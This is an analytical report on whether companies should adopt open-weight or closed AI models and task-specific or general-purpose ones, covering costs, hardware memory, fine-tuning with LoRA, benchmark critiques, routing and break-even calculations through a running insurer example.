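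Gateway customers also differ from companies in general. People use a gateway because it lets them change models with one line of code, as Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* points out. OpenRouter, a similar service, had also shown a much higher open-weight share than the surveys did. Open-weight models averaged about 27 per cent of its tokens over the 13 months to November 2025, while Menlo found an 11 per cent share in enterprises.

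Vercel's gateway is also a small part of the market. Clubic puts its traffic at more than 100 trillion tokens a month. Fireworks, a hosting provider, says it serves more than 40 trillion a day, according to Constellation Research, and that over 95 per cent of them go to models specialised on customers' own data. The company has an interest in reporting a high figure, but if this one is roughly right, Fireworks handles about twelve times as many tokens as Vercel's gateway, and most business use of open-weight models happens outside that gateway.

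### What large companies say and spend

Big companies looked much less keen on open models at the start of 2026. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported a survey of 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Their firm, the venture capital company a16z, calls it a survey of chief information officers. Over a third of respondents preferred closed models, a share that had risen steadily since March 2024. They cited how fast the closed models were improving, a shortage of AI staff, and data security.

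The other two thirds didn't necessarily prefer open models, since many may have had no preference. a16z has invested in OpenAI, and it did not choose the executives at random. It warns that the sample may overrepresent companies that are ahead in using AI. The results came out in January, before DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. They are good evidence that large companies were comfortable with closed models in 2025, but weak evidence of what they use now.

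Spending data could settle some of this, but little has been published. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, quotes Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, which handles companies' expenses. In August, Kharazian called the growth in spending on open-weight models "marginal but meaningful" and said that adoption jumps whenever a new Chinese model gets attention, but Kulp gives no figures. Spending also understates the use of cheap models, and a company that runs a model on rented servers may only have a larger cloud bill that doesn't identify the model. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp that open-weight models were among clients' top three topics of conversation but that he did not see them in use "at scale".

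A few large companies have gone much further. AT&T, the American telephone company, runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70 per cent within a year, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Financial Times report. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so small price differences add up. A typical large company in late 2026 probably has one or two open-weight projects, perhaps still in testing, and does most of its AI work with closed models.

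### Why companies choose them, and what stops them

Price is the reason that companies mention most. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, reports that American companies are turning to Chinese models because they cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's and work well enough. It names three users:

- Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen.
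- DoorDash, the food delivery company, sends some tasks in an internal system to Moonshot's Kimi.
- Cursor, a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

Unlike the other two, Cursor modified Kimi and sold the result as its own product, so customers may not have known they were using a Kimi derivative.

Cursor also had reason to want independence from its suppliers, since one of them, Anthropic, sells a rival coding tool. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that one attraction of open-weight models is avoiding the risk that an AI laboratory will launch a competing product. SmartBear is testing whether to move some of its requests to an open-weight model. After spending a year and a half finding out what was useful without worrying much about cost, it now wants to do the same things for less.

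Companies disagree about whether open weights protect their data. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, built an internal chat service on open-weight models and never sends customer data to outside closed models, according to Infostart. Closed developers can also change their terms for reasons unrelated to a particular customer. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of customer data so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it acknowledged that the change hurt it with customers. Yet the executives in a16z's survey gave data security as a reason to prefer closed models, and about 80 per cent were comfortable getting models directly from the laboratories, up from about 40 per cent in March 2024. Preferring closed models makes sense for a company with nobody to maintain a model server. Keeping medical letters in the building helps the insurer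 only if its own servers are at least as secure as the supplier's.

Downloading a model also lets a company keep the same version, whereas a provider can change a rented model without renaming it. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, and the service passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. A company that had tested Fable 5 in June was then using a slightly different product. Most gateway customers don't seem to mind such changes. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports Vercel's finding that a model has a "half-life" of about six weeks, and Clubic adds that three in four teams leave a model for another within a month of its peak. The insurer has more reason to care, because a policyholder might dispute in November how it handled a claim in March. With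 a downloaded model, the insurer can run the claim again on the same weights.

The main obstacle is the work involved. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that a company has to choose a model, decide how to host it and where to start, and then work out how to govern it. Tanium found that an open-weight model matched closed ones on some tasks, but Kaur was unsure about offering customers a Chinese one. The proposed American disclosure rule would add to that worry. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, found similar obstacles in an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Users complained about steep learning curves and weaker performance, but liked having control and not depending on a platform that might change. The posts end in January 2025, so the complaints about performance are out of date. Many are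 from hobbyists, but a company without specialist staff would still face the learning curve.

### What the Fable 5 suspension showed about suppliers

Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 without warning for nearly three weeks in June 2026 because of a US government order. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order took effect immediately. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who said the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

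Vercel's data show that within four days of its launch, Fable 5 was getting 22 requests on the company's gateway for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. When it came back on 1 July, traffic returned almost exactly to its old level, but nine in ten teams that used it that month had never used it before. Many of the early users had presumably found an alternative while it was unavailable and saw no reason to switch back.

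Z.ai saw a chance to sell reliability. *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open*, published by The Context, an anonymous website, says that Z.ai's founder announced GLM-5.2 the next day, expressed regret at the sudden loss of access to "certain frontier models" and set the launch for 5:21. But Z.ai had not yet published the weights, so for the first few days anyone who switched to GLM-5.2 for security of supply depended on Z.ai's own service, which Z.ai or the Chinese government could have switched off.

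Most companies can protect themselves cheaply by testing a second model in advance. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, and 81 per cent of the companies in a16z's survey were already testing or using three or more model families. Having the weights on hand protects against something worse, such as an order covering all of a country's models. The insurer could get most of that protection by downloading an open-weight model and checking that it sorts claims properly, without paying to run it every day.

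### Will the model fit?

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a company has to hold all the model's weights in the memory of its AI processors. All but the smallest model in the table use only a fraction of their weights for each token (40 billion out of 753 billion in GLM-5.2). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use different weights.

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. Developers often train with two bytes per parameter. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, in one byte or half a byte, which saves memory but can make the model's answers worse.

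| Model | Parameters | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small language model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | about 750 billion | 1,500 GB | 750 GB | 375 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A common AI server has eight processors with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. GLM-5.3 fits at one byte per parameter and leaves about 380 GB free. The server needs some of that space to store intermediate results for every token the model has read, and these grow with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Kimi K3 does not fit even at half a byte per parameter, so a company would need at least two such servers working together.

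Real files are somewhat larger than the table suggests. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, ran a version of GLM-5.2 with four-bit weights. Each group of 16 weights also shares an eight-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight (4 + 8/16), or about 424 GB for 753 billion parameters. Some parts of the network stay at higher precision, and the finished model takes up about 465 GB. If Kimi K3 needed as much per parameter, it would take up about 1,730 GB, too much even for eight of the newer Nvidia B200 processors, which together hold about 1,500 GB. Most companies that want Kimi K3 will therefore rent it from a host, which is why Moonshot's licence terms for hosts matter.

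### One developer, eight weeks

Peng and colleagues work at Pegatron, a Taiwanese manufacturer that builds AI servers and so would benefit if more companies ran their own models. They compared two ways of running a coding agent on one of the company's software projects. For 28 days from 11 May 2026, a developer used Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and later 4.8 through the API. For the next 28 days, the same developer used Opencode, an open-source agent, with GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2 on Pegatron's own hardware. The developer added about 76,000 lines of code with Claude and about 80,000 with GLM.

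GLM-5.2 needed four B200 processors, which the study prices at $4 an hour each, or $16 an hour in total. The study calculates one developer's cost first for 160 hours, a normal working month, assuming colleagues pay for the rest, and then for all 672 hours in the 28 days.

| Cost over 28 days | Claude by API | GLM, shared hardware (160 hours) | GLM, reserved hardware (672 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
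| Model or hardware | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, support staff and space | none | $893 | $893 |
| Developer's time fixing mistakes | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

GLM cost 40 per cent less than Claude on shared hardware but 44 per cent more on reserved hardware. On reserved hardware, the two cost the same if the developer pays for about 405 hours, or 60 per cent of the month (16h + 893 + 2,406 = 9,774, where h is the number of hours). Above that, Claude is cheaper.

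The two GLM columns differ only because of idle hardware. The developer processed the same 906 million tokens in each, at a cost of $2.83 per million for 160 hours of hardware time and $11.87 per million for 672 hours. Claude's tokens cost 57 cents per million because an agent resends the whole conversation at every step, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed. This discount applied to 99.3 per cent of Claude's input, and without it the bill would have been $77,059.

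Claude was cheaper per token but cost more in total because it used 17 times as many tokens. Nearly all of them were earlier parts of the session that Claude Code sent again, at about 480,000 tokens per request. This difference in volume makes the 40 per cent saving less impressive, because at Opus prices, including the caching discount, the GLM period's traffic would have cost about $1,280, half as much as the shared hardware. Nobody has tested whether Opus could do the same work with so few tokens, but a company with a large Claude bill should probably try an agent that uses fewer tokens before it buys servers.

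The study also leaves out a third option, renting GLM-5.2. At Z.ai's list price of $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written, the same traffic would also have cost about $1,280, even without a caching discount. Adding the developer's time for repairs brings the total to about $3,700, well below either way of running GLM in-house. But Pegatron would have had to send its source code to an outside company, which it ran the model itself partly to avoid. On these figures, keeping the code in-house added about $2,200 a month per developer when the hardware was well shared, and over $10,000 when it was mostly idle.

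### The cost of repairs

The developer spent far more effort on repairs with GLM than with Claude. About 75 per cent of the saved changes in the GLM period were fixes, compared with 46 per cent in the Claude period, and the longest run of fixes was 58, compared with 18. The odds that a change was a fix were 2.6 to 4.9 times higher with GLM across small, medium and large changes. Many of the fixes in the Claude period were to the testing system and had little to do with Claude's mistakes, so the real gap may be wider.

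The study covers only one developer on one project, and that developer was the lead author, who knew what was being tested. A simple keyword search identified the fixes by finding words such as "fix" and "bug" in the developer's notes. The model, the agent software and the quantization all changed at once, so the study can't show which of them caused the extra fixes. It does show that models with similar benchmark scores can be very different to work with. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and Opus 4.8 scored 56.

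The repairs cost little in the table because the study assumes that each takes 15 minutes and that a senior engineer in Taiwan costs $35 an hour. GLM needed 162 more repairs, or 40.5 extra hours at 15 minutes each. Before labour, GLM was $5,332 cheaper on shared hardware, so the saving would disappear if an engineer cost about $132 an hour, as a senior engineer in the United States easily can. A discount of about 45 per cent from Anthropic would also eliminate the saving.

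Peng and colleagues also simulated sending the largest changes to Claude and everything else to GLM on shared hardware. In the simulation, this cost 26 per cent less than using Claude for everything, but the share of changes that were fixes rose from 49 to 65 per cent. Moving tasks to GLM saved money but led to more repairs, even for the smallest changes.

### What this means for the insurer

The insurer's 3,000 claims a day are a tiny load for a large model. If each claim takes 2,000 tokens, including the instructions, that makes 168 million tokens in 28 days. Processing them with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's price would cost about $235. Reserving Pegatron's four processors for the same period would cost $10,752, and the insurer would need about 137,000 claims a day before reserving them became cheaper than using Z.ai. If the claims could wait until evening and took no more than an hour a day to process,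 the insurer could rent the processors for just that hour and pay $448 over the 28 days.

By contrast, AT&T's 45 billion tokens a day would cost $63,000 a day at the same $1.40 per million. That is enough to reserve 164 of those four-processor sets around the clock, so running its own models saves money if it can handle the traffic with fewer.

Few companies are close to that size. The insurer would have to justify running its own large model by its need to keep medical letters in-house or use the same version for years. But a small language model that fits in 8 GB of memory would completely change the cost comparison, if it sorted the claims well enough.

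## When does a task-specific model serve a company better than a general-purpose one?

A company gains from a task-specific model mainly when the task is narrow, changes slowly and comes up very often, or when the data cannot leave the company. In most other cases, a cheap general-purpose model is the better choice because its developer pays to improve it. At Z.ai's prices, the insurer would pay about $3,000 a year to sort its 3,000 daily claims. Its own model could not save more than that in running costs, so it would be worthwhile only if it made fewer mistakes or kept the medical letters in-house.

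### The argument for small models

An agent calls a language model many times while it works, and most companies send all of those calls to one large general-purpose model. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that small language models should handle most of them. They work at Nvidia, which sells chips for both kinds of model, and some of the small models they offer as evidence are Nvidia's own. Their argument has seven premises:

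1. Small models are already good enough. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and code while running about 15 times faster.
2. They are cheaper. Running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion, and fine-tuning it takes only a few hours of processor time.
3. They are easier to change, so a company can retrain one overnight when a rule or a format changes.
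4. An agent uses only a small part of what a language model can do. Much of the long prompt exists to keep a generalist within that part.
5. Other software reads most of an agent's output, so the format has to be right every time. A model trained on a single format slips less often.
6. An agent can call different models for different steps, so a company can keep a large model for the steps that need one.
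7. Every call leaves a record that the company can later use as training data.

Narrow use and strict formats are good reasons to train a model for one task, but they aren't reasons to choose a small model, because a company can fine-tune a large one too. The cost argument for small models is also weaker than it was. GLM-5.2 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about a sixth as much computation, rather than a tenth or a thirtieth.

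Belcak and colleagues answer several objections, including that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning closes the gap, and that agents break work into steps so simple that broader understanding adds little. The second reply depends on the steps being simple, and a step may not be simple even when the text is short and plain. For example, if a claimant mentions that a brother was driving, the right queue for the claim depends on who the policy covers.

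Another objection is that a host can keep its processors busy with many customers' requests, while a company's specialised model sits idle between requests. Belcak and colleagues concede that "the jury is still out" on this. Pegatron's figures support the objection, since its own model cost less than Claude on shared hardware but more on reserved hardware.

They cover less of what happens after the first year. General-purpose models get better and cheaper, while a specialised model stays the same until someone retrains it. Tasks also change. The insurer might start covering electric bicycles or add a fifth queue. An employee could rewrite a general-purpose model's instructions that afternoon, but a fine-tuned model might need new examples, which claims handlers would first have to sort by hand. Every specialised model also needs its own data, its own tests and someone to maintain it.

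Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could take over 40 to 70 per cent of the large-model calls in three open agent frameworks, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for running language models. The estimate does not show how well the small models would perform in those roles.

### How to train a model for one task

The insurer would start with its data. Belcak and colleagues suggest logging the calls, removing personal information, grouping similar requests to find recurring tasks, and collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The insurer already has 20,000 labelled claims, but the mix of examples matters as much as the number. If only 1 per cent of them went to the fraud team, a model could be 99 per cent accurate without ever sending a claim there.

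*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to assess transcripts. On one check, the model answered "Pass" in all 53 test cases. It scored 90.6 per cent because 48 of the cases were passes, but it missed all five failures. On another check, the developers had added examples that look like one answer but belong to the other, and the model got every case right.

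The next step is fine-tuning. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, W. Full fine-tuning can change every number in it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone, trains two much smaller tables, B and A, and adds their product to the original:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W. A higher rank allows a more complicated change to W but takes more memory to train.

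The trained numbers are stored in a small separate file called an adapter, and many adapters can share one base model. In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran 25 adapters on one processor with 80 GB of memory. Switching between them for 100 simultaneous users added only about 7 milliseconds to a request. The insurer could use one adapter for claims and another for complaints without buying a second machine.

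A company without enough labelled examples can use distillation, in which a large model labels thousands of claims and a small model is trained on them. The small model will also learn the large one's mistakes, so someone should check a sample of the labels by hand. The company also needs to read the large model's terms, which may restrict training on its output. The insurer needs distillation less, because its claims handlers' decisions are probably more accurate than a large model's labels.

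Finally, the insurer needs to test the model on claims that it kept out of training. These should be the most recent ones, because the model will have to sort future claims. The insurer should also remove any notes that handlers added after choosing a queue, or the model may learn to take the answer from them. A second held-out set helps to decide when to stop training. In *How Small Can You Go?* (2026), which compares models that extract merchants' names from bank transactions, scores peaked and then fell at some later points in training. Using the final test set to choose the peak would make the model look better than it is.

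The test also has to be large enough to detect a real difference between the models. Suppose a rented model sends 4 per cent of claims to the wrong queue and the fine-tuned one 3 per cent. With 2,000 test claims, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 10,000 claims, which the insurer receives in less than four days, the margin falls to half a point.

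### GPT-4 against 310 small models

The best-known evidence for small specialised models is LoRA Land, a paper by Zhao and colleagues at Predibase, which sells tools for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned ten open-weight models, the largest with 8.5 billion parameters, separately on each of 31 public tasks, using a LoRA rank of 8 and a single processor with 24 GB of memory. Of the 310 resulting models, 224 beat GPT-4, then one of the best models on sale.

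The reported 10-point lead over GPT-4 overstates the advantage of fine-tuning, because it compares GPT-4's average score of 0.661 with 0.756 for the best of ten fine-tuned models on each task, chosen after seeing the test results. The average fine-tuned model scored 0.688, 2.7 points above GPT-4. A company that fine-tuned Zephyr, the best single base model, for every task would have scored 0.742.

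Zhao and colleagues also deliberately gave every model plain instructions with at most one example. GPT-4 scored 0.014 at naming the topics of Reuters articles and 0.309 at judging the mood of tweets about Covid. GPT-4 can identify the topic of a news article, so it probably used the wrong labels or wrote them in the wrong format. The five tasks with the largest gaps account for two thirds of the task-specific models' headline lead, which shrinks to under 4 points without them. A few examples in the prompt might have removed much of the remaining lead.

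GPT-4 was well ahead on broad tasks. On Python programming, it scored 0.829 and the best fine-tuned model scored 0.433. On general knowledge, the scores were 0.774 and 0.589. The task most like the insurer's was sorting customer support calls by their transcripts. GPT-4 and the best fine-tuned model both sorted every call correctly, and the fine-tuned model needed only 1,245 training examples. When both models are this accurate, the choice depends on price and on where the company can send its data.

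BloombergGPT shows the risk of training a task-specific model from scratch. Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model in 2023 on its archive of financial documents mixed with general text. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, soon beat it on several finance tasks. Bloomberg had paid for a pre-training run and could not swap in a better base model when one appeared. A company with a LoRA adapter loses much less when general-purpose models improve, because it can download a newer base model and train a new adapter on the same examples.

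### Did a tiny model really triple ChatGPT's score?

In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022, on 187,542 examples of how to use software tools. The fine-tuned model passed 77.55 per cent of 1,100 test requests on the ToolBench benchmark, compared with 26 per cent for ChatGPT. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services, which rents out the computers that companies use for such training.

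The baseline was unfair because ChatGPT was limited to a single line of reasoning. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, had also tested a search method that lets a model back up from a dead end and try another route. ChatGPT had a pass rate of 64.8 per cent with that method. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) reported far lower scores for some of the same models on another version of the test.

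| Model and method | Jhandi and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned OPT-350M | 77.55% | not tested | not tested |
| ChatGPT, single line of reasoning | 26.0% | 40.2% | no score |
| ChatGPT, with search | no score | 64.8% | no score |
| GPT-4, single line of reasoning | no score | 57.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4, with search | no score | 71.1% | 18.5% |
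| ToolLLaMA (7 billion parameters), with search | 30.18% | 66.7% | 8.2% |

ToolLLaMA's score ranges from 8 to 67 per cent depending on who ran the test, so the columns are not comparable. We can't conclude that the small model would beat GPT-4 by six points, and a threefold lead over ChatGPT looks very unlikely under better conditions.

The training data and the scoring also give reasons to doubt the result. ChatGPT produced the solutions in the benchmark's training data, and Qin and colleagues kept only the successful ones. A model trained on them could therefore do somewhat better than ChatGPT, but doing three times better suggests that the scoring favoured the format the model had practised. Another ChatGPT model scored the written solutions without running the tools. Jhandi and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised their model for this benchmark and that it may need frequent retraining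 as tools change. Their study is decent evidence that a tiny model can learn one strict format, but very weak evidence that it can replace a current general-purpose model in an agent.

### Comparisons with current general-purpose models

Studies still often compare task-specific models with weak baselines. *Best of Both Worlds* (October 2026) compares a small fine-tuned model with GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) uses much newer baselines, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but gives them no examples of the task, while its small models were trained on it.

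*Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) tested whether models could tell posts in an anxiety forum from posts in three other mental health forums. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of anxiety posts that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.846 with instructions alone. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812, and the cheaper general-purpose GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.806. A model with 110 million parameters, of an older type that assigns labels and can't write text, scored 0.831, but it had about 29,600 training posts, three times as many as the 3-billion-parameter model.

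Huynh and Pham then deleted the names of the conditions from the posts, because 69 per cent of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model lost 25.4 points, more than any other model, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 8.6. If these are points of the same F1 score, the fine-tuned model fell to about 0.56 and Luna to 0.72, which turned a near tie into a clear win for the general-purpose model. The fine-tuned model had relied on the condition names, a shortcut that worked on the test data. An insurer's model could similarly send every claim with the word "whiplash" to the fraud team, and an ordinary accuracy test on old claims would not reveal it.

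Small models often do well without any fine-tuning. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) gave 16 open-weight models and GPT-5 the same 30 tool-using tasks, across six levels of difficulty. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, passed 60.0 per cent, and GPT-5 passed 59.6 per cent.

| Kind of task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, no tools | 100% | 80% |
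| Using one tool | 100% | 98% |
| Using two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing the next step from a result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining several sources | 40% | 42% |
| Long planning under fixed constraints | 0% | 10% |

Each passed task cost one-fifteenth as much with Gemma on a desktop computer as with GPT-5, and one-third as much with Gemma on a rented processor. This supports Belcak and colleagues' view of simple steps, although OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with much stronger models. Each middle row rests on only 45 paired runs, too few to establish that the models are equal. Both models were unreliable at the harder levels, so a company would not have wanted either to plan without supervision.

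A company can also improve a model's prompt instead of training the model. In *Meta-Tool* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model with carefully chosen examples in its prompt tied with GPT-5 on one test of writing tool calls. Both scored only 38 per cent, but preparing a prompt takes much less work than maintaining a model.

A cheap general-purpose model is often the strongest competitor to a fine-tuned one. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 86.8 per cent of medical questions correctly, 1.5 points below the best model tested, at a seventh of the price. A thousand correct answers cost 32 cents, so a hospital would save very little by training its own model. However, most of the other small models in the comparison performed well below human experts.

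Large general-purpose models still clearly lead on broad work. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on companies' data tasks in five areas, including forecasting and compliance. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, 8 to 10 points ahead of the next three models, all closed and general-purpose. For work this varied, it would be hard even to collect the right examples to train a task-specific model.

### Harvey's specialist is one of the largest open-weight models

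Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, gave up an earlier fine-tuned legal model after general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 beat it on Harvey's own benchmark, according to Sacra's investment research note *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Harvey then relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI is also an investor in Harvey.

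In August 2026 Harvey tried again with Tenet, a task-specific model built on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes training the model on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, each with a short request from a partner, a folder of documents and a list of about 50 points that good work should cover. The model tried each assignment several times, another model graded the attempts, and training made the better ones more likely. Harvey used LoRA at a rank of 64 on about 150 Nvidia B300 processors for two months. That is about 216,000 processor-hours, or about $860,000 at the $4 an hour that Peng and colleagues assumed for an older chip, excluding pay for the lawyers who helped write the data.

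Harvey says Tenet fully completed almost twice as many assignments as plain Kimi K3 on a held-out part of its Legal Agent Benchmark, a gain of 9 percentage points. That implies a rise from roughly 10 to 19 per cent, so Tenet still missed at least one requirement in about four out of five assignments. The gain on contract work was 2 points. Tenet came second on the main benchmark and first on contracts.

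Harvey wrote the benchmark, and the training assignments share its structure. Outsiders also get different results. Moonshot cites on its Kimi website a run by Artificial Analysis in which untuned Kimi K3 completed 26.7 per cent of assignments and Claude Fable 5 completed 14.2 per cent. The base model was therefore already strong at this work, and scores from different set-ups can't be compared.

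Tenet also outperformed Kimi K3 on another company's test of corporate law work, which is stronger evidence because Tenet had not trained on that test. But part of the gain came from the surrounding software, since Harvey reports that running plain Kimi K3 in Harvey's own set-up raised the score from 58.8 to 67.5 per cent. A company considering fine-tuning should probably improve the tools and instructions around its model first.

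Harvey's narrower models seem to be better value. Harvey trained GLM-5.2 to fill in tables from up to 10,000 documents at a time, and reports that its citation quality was 12.1 points higher than that of the best alternatives, at about a tenth of the cost per cell. It also trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a simulated law firm's files. This training cut the cost of each search by 90 per cent, largely because the model no longer had to reread the same files for every question. Tenet was still a research preview, and Harvey had not yet put this work into production.

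### Sending the hard cases to a larger model

A company can choose a model for each request, which is called routing. This can be as simple as using a table that assigns one model to each type of task. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), this method got 262 of 294 items right, compared with 245 for Claude Opus 5, the best single model, and cost 57 per cent less.

The savings depend on how often a cheap model is good enough. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) calculates that a perfect router would beat the best single model by only 2.4 points on 14 benchmarks. Letting the router pick the cheapest model within a point of the best would cut its cost by 5 per cent, because the expensive model usually won by a wide margin. Companies' everyday work is probably easier than those benchmarks, so a cheap model may be good enough more often.

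The insurer could have a small model sort each claim into a queue and send the uncertain ones to a larger model or a person. A language model gives a probability for each answer, so the insurer might send on every claim where the most likely queue has a probability below 90 per cent. If the small model costs p per claim, the large one costs P, and a share h of claims goes to the large model, the average cost per claim is p + hP. With invented prices of 0.2 cents and 2 cents and a share of 15 per cent, the average is half a cent.

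This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The transcript model that answered "Pass" every time might have been confident in all five cases it missed. The insurer should therefore also send a random sample of confident answers for checking. If the medical letters have to stay inside its own systems, it needs a large model there too.

### How many claims before it pays?

The break-even point is the fixed cost of building the model divided by the saving on each call. Mistakes cost money too, so the saving has to include them:

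N = F / [(p₁ − p₂) + L(e₁ − e₂)]

Here N is the number of calls needed to break even, F is the fixed cost, p₁ and p₂ are the prices per call of the general-purpose and the task-specific model, e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, and L is the average cost of an error.

The following numbers are invented. Building and testing a claims model costs $60,000. The insurer pays 2 cents a claim for an expensive general-purpose model, and its own model would cost 0.2 cents a claim. The general-purpose model sends 4 per cent of claims to the wrong queue, and each of these errors costs $5 of staff time. The last column repeats the calculation after a 13-fold fall in the general-purpose model's price, to 0.15 cents a claim.

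| Error rate of the insurer's model | Saving per claim now | Break-even now | Break-even after the price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (the same) | 1.8 cents | 3.3 million claims, or 3 years | Never |
| 3% (one point better) | 6.8 cents | 880,000 claims, or 10 months | 1.2 million claims, or 13 months |
| 4.5% (half a point worse) | −0.7 cents | Never | Never |

At 2 cents a claim, one percentage point of accuracy is worth almost three times the whole price difference. After the price fall, only accuracy can justify the insurer's model. If that model's own running costs also fell 13-fold, the number of claims needed in the first row would become 43 million, or about 40 years of work.

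In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. They estimated that it fell by about 47 per cent each quarter, or thirteen-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a hard science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

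Prices would probably fall more slowly for the insurer, because models could already sort support calls perfectly in 2024. Roodman and Bye found that the annual price drop is 75-fold when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from researchers at MIT, estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. Even a 4.7-fold annual drop would stretch the break-even in the first row from three years to 24. To benefit, the insurer would also have to keep switching to newer models and test each one.

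Prices fall gradually. If the general-purpose price fell steadily at the 13-fold rate and the insurer's own costs stayed the same, the insurer's price advantage would disappear after about 11 months. By then it would have recovered about $5,700 of its $60,000. Upkeep would reduce the savings further. With the invented prices for today and equal error rates, the insurer saves $19,700 a year, so $20,000 of annual retraining would use up the entire saving.

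Two published examples show how much the savings from a task-specific model depend on volume. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) reports that a small medical model would handle 10,000 cases a year for $72, compared with $110 to $128 for two general-purpose models. Saving at most $56 a year doesn't justify maintaining a model. The transcript model saved $3,480 a month at 10,000 evaluations a day, which could pay for some upkeep. However, that comparison was with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

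### Which model should a company choose?

A general-purpose model is the better choice for varied work, for tasks whose rules keep changing, and for tasks the company performs only a few hundred times a day. It is also the sensible way to start, because a company often doesn't know exactly what its task is until people have used a model for some months. That use also produces the logs and corrections needed to build a specialised model.

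A task-specific model is the better choice when a company handles millions of similar requests a year, can check the answers cheaply, and has found in a fair test that its own model makes fewer mistakes than a well-instructed general-purpose one. It can also be worth having when it isn't cheaper. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine tuned models happen* suggests using one at sites with poor internet connections and as a backup when an outside model fails. A strict limit on where the data can go is another good reason, although an untuned small model on the company's own machine may be enough.

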